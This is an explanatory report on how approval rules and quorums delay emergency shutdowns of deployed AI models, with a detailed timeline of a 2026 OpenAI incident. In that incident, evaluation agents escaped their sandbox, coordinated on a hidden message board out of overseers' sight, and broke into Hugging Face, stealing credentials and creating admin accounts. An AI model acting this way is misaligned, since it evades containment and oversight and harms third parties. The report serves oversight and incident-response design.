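# Approval delay and emergency response in the control of deployed AI models

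## Changes to a deployed model and who must approve them

A deployed AI model is a model in use, together with its written instructions, safeguards and access rules. The company that runs it can change any of these after release. Before an important change takes effect at a large developer, it usually goes through the engineers who propose it, a safety or security team, senior management and sometimes a board committee. Cloud providers, business customers and governments may also have a say. A "stakeholder" is anyone with a formal or practical say in the change.

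Requiring stakeholders to approve changes makes it harder for one hasty or self-interested person to alter a service that millions of people use. But unless the rules make an exception, the requirement also delays urgent repairs when the model is already doing damage and an engineer has a fix ready. Companies therefore have to decide how much agreement to require, and whether to require the same amount in an emergency.

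### What can change, and in which direction

Five parts of a running AI service matter most here:

- the weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training, and which change when the company trains the model further or swaps in another version;
- the system prompt, a standing text of instructions that the model receives before the user's own words;
- safety classifiers, usually smaller models that screen requests and answers and block some of them;
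- tool permissions, which settle whether the model can browse the web, run code or act in other software;
- user access, meaning who may use the model, and how heavily.

A tightening change restricts a model's behaviour, permissions or availability. OpenAI made a large tightening change in July 2026, after AI agents in one of its security evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The pause restricted internal use and did not affect public products.

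A loosening change widens what a model does or who can use it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out the company's rules for the most severe risks. It gives the example of enabling fine-tuning on an existing model, which lets customers train it further on their own data.

A restoration returns a model or function to use after an emergency restriction. OpenAI carried out a series of restorations after its July pause. Engineers fairly soon reopened a narrower and more secure path for running code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide whether each could resume. In mid-August, a significant number had still not resumed.

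Restoring a function resembles loosening a restriction, since both let the model do more. But someone has already accepted the function once, so the approver now has to judge whether the fault is gone and whether the repair will hold. The restored function may also differ somewhat from the original. OpenAI's workloads, for example, resumed under stricter isolation than they had before the incident.

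The same type of change can tighten or loosen the restrictions on a model. A rollback, which replaces the current version of a model or its settings with an earlier one, tightens them if the newer version was too permissive, but loosens them if the newer version had a safeguard that the earlier one lacks. A single edit to a system prompt can tighten restrictions on some subjects while loosening them on others.

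### Why companies want more than one signature

The usual reason for requiring a second person to approve a change is to catch mistakes. People who write a change tend to test for the faults they have already thought of, and a reviewer with a different job may think of others. OpenAI requires a formal change process for models with High capability, which it defines as capability that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Staff must authorise, document, test and approve every modification to systems, applications and infrastructure before it goes live, and changes to critical infrastructure should have several approvers.

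Another reason is that an insider with enough access could quietly alter a widely used model or strip the safeguards from a copy. An outsider who compromised that person's account could do the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats this as a serious threat once models can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers should then be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not get significant help towards a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic makes this recommendation to the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone. It plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for problems, including concerning behaviour by AI systems that work inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written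 to meet Californian and European law, lists multi-party approval among the controls on access to unreleased weights.

People who depend on the model also have an interest in nobody changing it carelessly, whether by expanding or withdrawing it. A business may have built its customer service on the model, and a hospital or school may have planned its working day around it. The fear of a rogue insider is mostly a reason to require broad approval for loosening a model's restrictions, because a person who wants to misuse a model usually needs it to do more. Dependence on the service is also a reason to get a second opinion before anyone switches the model off, which adds delay in the cases where delay can be most dangerous.

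### OpenAI's approval chain

In a progress report for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described its Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional body that assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership, which decides. The *Preparedness Framework* defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Above them, the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, oversees major model releases.

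Suppose a product team wants to offer fine-tuning on a model that has been on sale for some months. Someone must first decide whether the framework applies. It covers a new or updated deployment if the deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability and no existing safeguards report addresses its risks. Fine-tuning could well qualify, because the earlier reports assumed that customers could not retrain the model. If colleagues disagree about whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

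Testers then run automated evaluations in the areas OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. The results go to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper work, such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study by an outside party.

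If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which describes how severe harm could occur, what could prevent it, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. After reviewing the evidence, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions. It sends its recommendation to leadership, which makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's committee can observe the process, review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

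The rules require only one person's consent, that of the chief executive. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words lacks "the ability to 'filibuster'". This clause is meant to prevent delay, but it also means the advisory group cannot block a bad decision by the chief executive. Only the board can do that, and the decision-making rules do not require a launch to wait for the board. In an update on its safety practices, OpenAI also gave the committee the job of approving a framework with success criteria for launches, rather than each launch.

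The arrangement was still in force well into 2026. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it called the older document "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new text refers readers to the older one's appendix for details of who decides. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, applies the older framework to Astra, the company's first model to reach the top rating, Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI had announced in August that it would develop that framework further, and according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on new rules for training runs in late September.

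### Launching and withdrawing

In the reverse case, customers have used fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals, and an engineer wants to switch the feature off tonight. Switching it off could not bring the model to a new capability threshold, so on a plain reading it needs no Capabilities Report and no recommendation from the advisory group. To this extent, the *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes switching a feature on from switching it off, as a side effect of how it defines its scope. It does not specify who may switch the feature off.

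If evidence emerges that safeguards are failing, OpenAI commits to validating the information and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient, but not to restricting the model in the meantime. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, staff can request a fast track through the advisory group, whose chair should coordinate with leadership for "immediate reaction as needed". This emergency procedure has no deadline, and its only provision for an unreachable leader is the general power to designate someone. The board's power to reverse decisions would extend to ordering a model's withdrawal, but boards are not designed to act quickly.

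The change-management rule is even less clear. It requires staff to have rollback procedures and several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, but it leaves open whether a rollback is itself a change that needs several approvers. An engineer who needs to roll back a model at night therefore has a reason to wait for a colleague. Requiring a second approver may well be right, but OpenAI has not published an answer. A team would normally find out during safety drills what each member thinks they are allowed to do, but the same revision of the framework gave drills lower priority, in favour of having the company's testers continuously attack its safeguards.

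OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident response plan and response teams that investigate incidents and, if necessary, act to contain them. This seems to let the teams act before getting approval. The public summary of the plan does not specify who can withdraw a model, though the plan itself may well do so. OpenAI also says in the framework that it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, but it does not assign anyone to withdraw the model when that happens.

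Anthropic spreads the decision to go ahead a little more widely. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and make the final decision on any deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board. But if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already impose, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve. This extra requirement is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument easy to believe. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust power to request outside reviews of these reports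 and to approve the choice of reviewers.

Anthropic's procedures give about as little detail on withdrawing a model as OpenAI's do. The chapters on risk reports and governance make the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions, but they don't distinguish launching a model from removing one. One rule does depend on whether a change raises risk. Anthropic may depart from the safeguards it has described if it tracks and reports noteworthy departures, and it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise risk. That last condition doesn't cover temporary changes, so Anthropic could briefly loosen a safeguard and explain it in a later report.

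The pattern probably reflects the purpose of these policies, which were written mainly to decide whether a company should go forward with a model. They give much less space to who may withdraw a model that millions of people already use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the policies of twelve companies. It found provisions on accountability in all twelve and conditions for halting deployment plans in nine. It defines those conditions as commitments to stop deploying if worrying capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. They typically apply to a model that has not yet been released. For example, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic, in the original version of its policy, committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before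 its models reached the next capability level.

### Approval latency

Approval latency is the time from a proposal to change a model until everyone who must consent has done so. Detection comes before approval, when someone notices a problem and learns enough to propose a fix. Execution comes after approval, when engineers and machines carry out the decision. Delays can occur at any of these stages, and each stage needs different improvements. For example, better monitoring can speed up detection, but it won't shorten the two days a company's directors take to meet.

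Figures from OpenAI's research systems give a rough idea of how long each stage of an emergency response takes, though they concern internal use and are partly targets. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the company's central stopping system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision. At their limits, these times add up to just over an hour. Carrying out the stop takes about one per cent of that, so a faster stopping system would save almost no time. The teams spend the second half-hour diagnosing the problem as well as deciding what to do, so only part of it is approval delay.

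If the teams cannot conclusively show within that half-hour that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This default matters more than the length of the half-hour. It means that an unresolved argument ends in a tightening change, and that the time for arguing is limited. The *Preparedness Framework* sets no such limit in its decision-making rules for public models. The closest it comes is a suggested measure of how well safeguards work, the time it takes to patch a newly known jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its refusals). That measure combines approval time with engineering time, so an outsider could not tell from it which of the two had delayed a slow patch.

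## How approval rules trade delay against error

The time it takes to approve a change depends partly on the quorum, which is the number of approvals, k, that a rule requires from a group of n people. A company that sets a high quorum has to wait for the slower members of the group, and it also changes which mistakes the group makes. Suppose an engineer proposes an emergency stop, such as switching off a model or withdrawing its access to the web. The group might approve the stop when there is no emergency (a false stop) or fail to approve it when there is one (a missed emergency). Raising the quorum makes false stops rarer and missed emergencies more common.

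A company can estimate these effects before it writes its rules. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much delay and error depend on the quorum. Five approvers each take two hours on average to reply. Each recognises 80% of real emergencies and mistakes 5% of other situations for emergencies.

### How long a quorum takes

Suppose the company messages all n approvers at once, and each replies independently after a random time that averages m. The simplest assumption is that these times follow an exponential distribution, which means that someone who has not yet replied is just as likely to reply in the next minute as in any earlier one. While n people have still to answer, replies come in n times as fast as they would from one person, so the first arrives after m/n on average. The remaining n − 1 people produce the next reply after a further m/(n − 1), and so on. The expected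 wait for k replies is therefore:

m × [1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)]

Computer engineers use the same formula. *Rateless Codes for Near-Perfect Load Balancing in Distributed Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2018), a paper about dividing a calculation among many machines, states it in an appendix to help analyse delays.

If five approvers each take an average of two hours to reply, the company waits an average of 0.4 hours for one reply, 1.57 hours for three and 4.57 hours for all five. The wait between the fourth and fifth replies averages two hours, because the company is then waiting for a single person. Collecting all five replies takes more than eight hours about 9% of the time, while the first reply almost never takes that long.

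The formula counts all replies, including refusals. In a real emergency the company needs votes in favor of stopping, and some approvers will fail to see the problem. When enough of them see it to reach the quorum, the average wait is 0.54 hours for a quorum of one, 1.28 hours for two and 2.28 hours for three.

### How often the group is wrong

If one vote is enough to stop the model, a false alarm from any of the five approvers causes a false stop. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The group misses a real emergency only if all five fail to recognise it, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If all five must agree, they catch a real emergency only when every one of them recognises it. That happens 33% of the time, so they miss 67%. The binomial distribution gives the probabilities for rules that require two, three or four votes.

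| Votes needed to stop | Average wait for that many replies | False stops | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.40 hours | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.90 hours | 2.3% | 0.67% |
| 3 of 5 | 1.57 hours | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.57 hours | 0.003% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 4.57 hours | 0.00003% | 67% |

The false-stop column is a percentage of the proposals that concern no emergency, and the last column is a percentage of the real emergencies. If only one proposal in ten concerns a real emergency, a hundred proposals under the one-of-five rule produce about ten justified stops and twenty false ones. Staff who see two false stops for every justified one may begin to ignore all stops.

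Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems for oil and gas plants have the same problem. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, lists the harms of a false shutdown: lost production, less confidence in the system, strain on equipment, and a higher risk of accidents when the plant restarts. Sometimes a false activation is itself dangerous, as when an airbag inflates during normal driving. Stopping a model that a hospital is using in the middle of a shift could also be dangerous, so a company should take this harm into account.

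### Asking people one at a time

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared how two extreme forms of organisation combine the errors of the people in them. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes up one level at a time and succeeds only if every level approves. In a polyarchy, it succeeds as soon as one person approves, and anyone who refuses it leaves it for the next person. A hierarchy of five therefore makes the same errors as the five-of-five rule, and a polyarchy of five makes the same errors as the one-of-five rule.

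Asking people one at a time is slower than messaging everyone at once. In the example, five sign-offs take ten hours on average in sequence and 4.57 hours in parallel. A polyarchy that asks one person at a time takes about 2.5 hours in a real emergency, since the first person asked usually agrees. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, reach the same ranking, with delay doing the least harm under simultaneous review and the most in a hierarchy.

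Companies still use hierarchies because they save reviewers' time. The first reviewer rejects most bad proposals, so in the example a proposal made when there is no emergency takes 1.05 reviews on average, compared with five in a committee. This makes sense for routine changes, where many proposals are poor and few are urgent. For an emergency stop, the time saved isn't worth the delay, because several more hours of damage are much worse than taking a few minutes of five people's time.

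### The best quorum

To choose a quorum, a company has to compare the harm from a missed emergency, M, with the harm from a false stop, F. Let p be the probability, before anyone votes, that a proposal concerns a real emergency. Let h be the probability that an approver votes to stop in a real emergency, and f the probability that they vote to stop when there is none.

Each vote to stop multiplies the odds of a real emergency by h/f, which is 16 in the example. Each vote against multiplies them by (1 − h)/(1 − f), or about 0.21. The odds start at p/(1 − p). After k votes to stop and n − k votes against, stopping has the lower expected cost if:

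[p/(1 − p)] × (h/f)^k × [(1 − h)/(1 − f)]^(n − k) > F/M

Taking logarithms and solving for k gives:

k > { ln[(1 − p)F/(pM)] + n ln[(1 − f)/(1 − h)] } / ln[h(1 − f)/(f(1 − h))]

The best quorum is the smallest whole number that satisfies this. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derived the general rule for committees of a fixed size, and *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Koh, 2005) gives the version for equally skilled members. Koh writes about firms choosing investments, but the same mathematics applies if a real emergency replaces a good investment.

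Suppose one proposal in ten concerns a real emergency. If a missed emergency and a false stop do equal harm, the right-hand side is 2.31 and the best quorum is three. If a missed emergency does 100 times as much harm as a false stop, the right-hand side falls to 1.24 and the best quorum to two. At 10,000 times, one vote is enough. Above about 22,000 times, the right-hand side is negative, and the company should stop the model as soon as anyone proposes it. Requiring all five to agree makes sense only if a false stop does over 1,500 times as much harm as a missed emergency. It is hard to think of a public AI model that would meet this condition, except perhaps one that keeps people alive.

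A company can't know these costs precisely, but rough estimates may be enough. In the example, the cost ratio has to change by a factor of 76 to move the best quorum by one vote. Two teams will choose the same quorum even if one puts the cost of a missed emergency at 30 times that of a false stop and the other puts it at 200 times. The best quorum is similarly insensitive to the share of proposals that respond to real emergencies. With M at 100F, it is two whether that share is one in ten or one in a hundred.

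The quorum should also rise by less than one vote for each member added to the group, as Sah and Stiglitz show. In the example it rises by about 0.36, so a company that adds three reviewers should require roughly one more vote. Companies that add a department to the approval list after each incident, and require every department to sign, move away from the best rule each time.

A larger group with a low quorum can be both faster and more accurate. With ten approvers of the same quality and a quorum of three, the wait for replies is 0.67 hours, compared with 0.90 hours for two-of-five. False stops fall from 2.3% to 1.2%, and missed emergencies from 0.67% to less than 0.01%. However, the company has to train ten people and wake them at night, and the gain depends on the ten making independent mistakes.

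### Adding the cost of waiting

The calculation so far leaves out the damage the model keeps doing while the approvers deliberate. Suppose again that M is 100F, and that this damage builds up evenly over a day, so each hour of a real emergency adds a little over 4F. Without the damage during the wait, the expected loss per proposal is 0.21F with a quorum of one, 0.09F with two and 0.58F with three, so two is best. With it, the figures rise to 0.43F, 0.62F and 1.48F, so one is best. A quorum of one is best whenever the full 100F builds up in less than about two and a half days. If it builds up more slowly, a quorum of two remains best.

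The company can also save time by reading replies as they come in. The first vote to stop raises the probability of a real emergency from 10% to 64%, and a second raises it to 97%. If the first reply is a vote against, the probability drops to about 2%. Koh proves that, when each further opinion takes time or other resources, the best procedure is to act if the probability is above an upper threshold, drop the proposal if it is below a lower one, and ask someone else if it is in between. As each opinion takes more resources, the thresholds move closer together and the group decides after hearing from fewer people.

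James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made an older version of this argument, which also covers bargaining, in "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (available online at Econlib). As a rule requires more people to agree, each person can expect less harm from decisions made against their interests, but reaching a decision takes more time and effort. The best rule minimises the sum of the expected harm and the effort of deciding. They expect that effort to rise steeply near unanimity, because the group then needs each member's agreement. Under a lower quorum, the group can turn to somebody else if one member asks for too much. They conclude that different kinds of decision should have different rules, with something close to unanimity where a decision could severely harm an individual.

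Approvers may also agree that something is wrong but disagree about the remedy, which could be a rollback, a new filter or a complete shutdown. In *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, Compte and Jehiel (2010) model a committee that considers proposals one at a time until enough members accept one. Requiring unanimity makes the search too long because it is hard to find a proposal that suits everyone. A lower threshold shortens the search but risks accepting a poor proposal. This is an argument for AI companies to agree on a standard first response before an emergency.

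### One person acting for everyone

A one-of-five rule lets any approver act for the whole group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this can go wrong even if everyone means well. In their model, each person independently estimates the value of an action and takes it if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more that person tends to overestimate the action's value. Suppose the true value is −1 and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, while the chance that at least one of five people would is 58%.

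The same problem arises in reverse when any one member can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. The 22.6% of false stops under the one-of-five rule and the 67% of missed emergencies under the five-of-five rule are both forms of this curse, so it doesn't justify requiring broad consent to a stop. It does suggest that one person should be able to force or block a stop only where one kind of error does much less harm than the other.

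The problem is also milder if someone can undo the action, though the group may still waste effort reversing mistakes, or members may repeatedly undo each other's actions. A company can usually switch a model back on, but it cannot recall weights that an employee has published.

An approver who can act alone can partly correct for the curse by considering what it would mean if everyone else disagreed. Under a one-of-five rule, an approver's vote to stop the model changes the result only if the other four see no emergency. The chance that the emergency is real is then only 0.35%, even though this approver sees one. If the two errors are equally harmful, the approver should hold back. If a missed emergency is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, the approver should still stop the model. Under a five-of-five rule, an approver's vote matters only if the other four vote to stop. The emergency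 is then 99.9% likely to be real, even if this approver sees nothing wrong. A thoughtful approver would therefore go along with the others, so the fifth signature would add delay without adding a check.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in their own model. If good and bad actions are equally common, two people who can each act alone should do so only when they estimate the value at 0.54 or more, and four people only at 1 or more. *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection* (2008) examines a similar idea in sensor systems, where the alarm is raised as soon as any one sensor has accumulated enough evidence to reach a set threshold. This rule becomes nearly as good as pooling all the data once the thresholds are high enough to make false alarms very rare. A company could likewise let any one approver stop a model but set a stricter standard of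 evidence. If the stricter standard cut each approver's false alarms from 5% to 1% and their recognition of real emergencies from 80% to 60%, a one-of-five rule would produce 4.9% false stops and miss 1% of emergencies. Both error rates are somewhat higher than with a two-of-five rule under the looser standard, but the stop would come in 0.78 hours on average rather than 1.28.

The other remedy is to defer to the group. In simulations with five people, a majority vote came close to the best possible result. Bostrom and colleagues concede, however, that much of what people now see as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have outvoted them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on this concession to argue that acting alone has mostly been beneficial. The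 history may be misleading, since people remember the dissidents who turned out to be right. But the objection has some merit inside a company, where an employee who thinks a popular model is dangerous already has strong reasons to keep quiet. A rule that lets one person stop the model could offset that pressure.

### When approvers are not independent

The calculations assume that approvers make mistakes independently. In practice, they often look at the same dashboard, read the same summary and have had the same training. Suppose that in 10% of real emergencies the dashboard shows nothing unusual and all five approvers miss the problem, while each still recognises 80% of emergencies overall. The one-of-five rule then misses 10% of emergencies instead of 0.03%, and the three-of-five rule misses 11%. The choice between these rules then hardly affects how many emergencies are missed, so a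 second source of information would help more than a different quorum.

Shared mistakes also cause false stops. If misleading evidence fools everyone in 2% of the cases with no emergency, three-of-five produces false stops in at least 2% of those cases, about seventeen times the earlier figure. Plant engineers include these shared failures in their calculations. Lundteigen and Rausand compare formulas for a system that needs two of three sensors to agree. The simplified versions count only shared failures, because separate failures are so unlikely to coincide.

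Reply times are not independent either. If all five approvers live in one time zone and sleep for the same eight hours, an emergency at midnight gets no reply until morning. For emergencies at random hours, this adds about 1.3 hours to the average wait for a first reply, raising it from 0.4 hours to 1.7. Hiring approvers in other time zones or paying someone to stay awake can fix this, but lowering the quorum can't. Approvers will also sometimes be unreachable. If each is out of reach one night in twenty, a company that needs all five cannot act on 23% of nights, while a company that needs three of the five cannot act on about one night in 860.

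Some approvers have interests of their own. The head of a product may lose revenue from a false stop and bear little of the harm from a missed emergency. If one of the five approvers never votes to stop, a three-of-five rule misses 18% of emergencies instead of 5.8%. If two never do, it misses 49%, while a one-of-five rule still misses under 1% and a five-of-five rule misses all of them. Sah and Stiglitz show that members with a common goal and reasonably good judgement do better by voting according to what they see than by voting the opposite way. This result offers limited reassurance here because it assumes the common goal and leaves out members who vote the same way whatever they see.

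Impatience can also distort the result. Suen (2012) models a group whose members gather evidence before choosing between two options. Members who already favour an option look for allies among those who want the discussion to end, and competition for those votes can produce a hasty decision. Under simple majority rule, one very impatient person can rush the whole group, and requiring a larger majority prevents this. One extremely patient person can prolong the discussion indefinitely only if the rule requires unanimity. In a dispute over an AI model, the patient person could be someone who benefits from the model staying on and can always ask for one more test.

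### When silence counts as consent

Under an ordinary approval rule, silence has the same effect as a refusal. A company can reverse this for emergency stops by setting a deadline and going ahead with the stop unless enough people object in time. OpenAI's half-hour pause rule for its research systems is a version of this. If everyone votes before the deadline, the two kinds of rule give the same result. With five voters, for example, "stop if three agree" is equivalent to "stop unless three object". Lundteigen and Rausand give the general form, in which if k of n votes trigger a shutdown, n − k + 1 opposing votes prevent it. The rules differ only when people fail to answer, which is likely if the deadline is short. With a mean reply time of two hours, each approver has a 22% chance of answering within 30 minutes.

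| Rule, with a 30-minute deadline | False stops | Real emergencies not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if 1 of 5 agrees | 5.4% | 38% |
| Stop if 3 of 5 agree | 0.001% | 96% |
| Stop unless 1 of 5 objects | 31% | 20% |
| Stop unless 3 of 5 object | 93% | 0.08% |

If silence counts as consent and it takes three objections to prevent a stop, the person who proposes the stop practically decides. Almost every real emergency leads to a stop within half an hour, but so does almost every false alarm. The company then has to be careful about who may propose a stop, because if twenty engineers can, the most alarmed of them can usually stop the model alone.

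Whether this default is right depends on what the company would do if it heard from nobody. Stopping without any votes does less expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)F. If one proposal in ten concerns a real emergency, a missed emergency must do more than nine times as much harm as a false stop. Below that ratio, the model should keep running when nobody answers. The calculation assumes that silence carries no information, which may be wrong. An approver who glances at the message and sees no emergency may not bother to answer, in which case silence is weak evidence against one.

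Late objections can reduce the harm from a false stop. In the example, a false stop lasts a little over an hour on average if the company lifts it once three approvers have objected, even after the deadline. F is then only the harm from a short interruption, so M is much more likely to exceed nine times F.

The company must also decide how many objections should prevent a stop. If one is enough, a single mistaken approver can block a justified stop, which accounts for most of the 20% in the table. One compromise is to let approvers express doubt without blocking the stop. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, 2018) study majority rules in which each member also has a veto, so a member can vote against a proposal without blocking it. They find that such rules leave nobody worse off than the usual forms of unanimity, and some people better off. They do not study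 silence, but an emergency rule could similarly distinguish "I am not convinced" from "this stop would itself be dangerous".

Someone can also abuse a rule that treats silence as consent by making a proposal when they know the approvers are asleep. If the proposal is to stop the model, the worst result is usually an unnecessary outage that lasts until morning. If the rule also covered changes that loosen controls, an employee could remove a safeguard at 3 a.m. and use the model without it for several hours.

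## Where the time goes between warning and shutdown

A finer division than detection, approval and execution splits an emergency response into six stages:

- detection of a sign of trouble;
- recognition of what the sign means and how serious it is;
- escalation to people with the authority to act;
- decision on a response, including any consent it needs;
- execution of the decision;
- verification that the response worked and that no copy of the model is still running.

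Approval delay is part of the decision stage. Even a company that requires no approvals will respond slowly if a team takes weeks to pass on a warning. Responders can also stop a model before working out what went wrong, which is usually the better order when stopping does little harm.

OpenAI has published enough dates and times from its July 2026 incident to measure most of these stages.

### An incident in internal testing

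The incident arose during internal evaluations, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with its safeguards on. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the incident did not affect customers' data or how any product worked. Nobody therefore had to consider customers before stopping the runs. With a public product, more people would have a say and stopping it would do more harm, so approval would probably take longer than it did here.

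The agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead, they used an internal service that supplies software packages as a message board, got onto the internet and eventually broke into Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

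### Warnings from May to July

An agent posted the first message on 12 May. On 26 May, agents first reached the internet through the package service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found other cases of forbidden internet access. Someone at OpenAI had therefore detected the problem about 54 days before the alert that led the company to stop the runs.

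It is unclear how that team interpreted the activity. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, concludes that staff decided not to interfere and not to tell their superiors. OpenAI states only that the team observed the activity, and that the leaders who handled the next incident, in early July, did not know about the board or what the messages meant. Either way, the information did not reach the people who needed it.

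The delay also gave later models material to learn from. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. On 11 June, about two weeks after the team's observation, OpenAI began training a new and highly persistent model with access to the same package service and to the messages that earlier models had left there. This seems to be the model that later drove the attack. OpenAI found that during one of the model's training runs, agents increasingly probed and exploited the systems around them and sometimes earned rewards for it.

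On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, which were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. They did not know that agents had gained administrator control of the service the evening before. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone was waiting for approval. The staff misjudged the emergency, and two weeks later the agents took data from Hugging Face for the first time.

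The agents used the package service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders found the administrator-level break-in, opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and took the service offline. They had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again by another route.

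The restart was at least as harmful as any of the delays. The security team had closed the weaknesses it knew about, and the rebuild happened to wipe the message board. But the people in charge did not know that agents had been cooperating for almost eight weeks. The team in May and the responders on 27 June had both seen the board. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what evidence they asked for.

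Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Better monitoring can reduce missed warnings, but the late-May and 27 June warnings had both reached somebody, so OpenAI lacked a duty to report them and a clear standard for stopping. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a shorter account published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have".

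### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The next relevant alert came twelve days after the restart. Wijk and colleagues found that in the meantime, OpenAI launched more sets of ExploitGym agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of these agents joined the message board. The attack wound down without intervention from OpenAI. Many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, and Hugging Face's security team cut off the intruders' network access on 13 July.

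Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

The decisive alert, about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. At 14:43 the agents were reading OpenAI's stored passwords and keys, 956 in all. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved its assigned challenge.

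OpenAI describes the stop as coming "shortly after investigating the initial alert", which suggests that the investigation took up most of the time. It does not say when a responder first read the alert or when someone first proposed a stop. The time of the alert may have contributed to the delay. In San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning, and the stops began at 10:37. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also fell on weekends, as did the busiest day of the attack on Hugging Face.

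Hugging Face also had trouble recognising the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were rated too low and nobody put them together in time. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them, because requests containing real attack commands look the same whether they come from an attacker or an investigator. Staff had to switch to a model they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. The company has also changed its alerts so that serious ones page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

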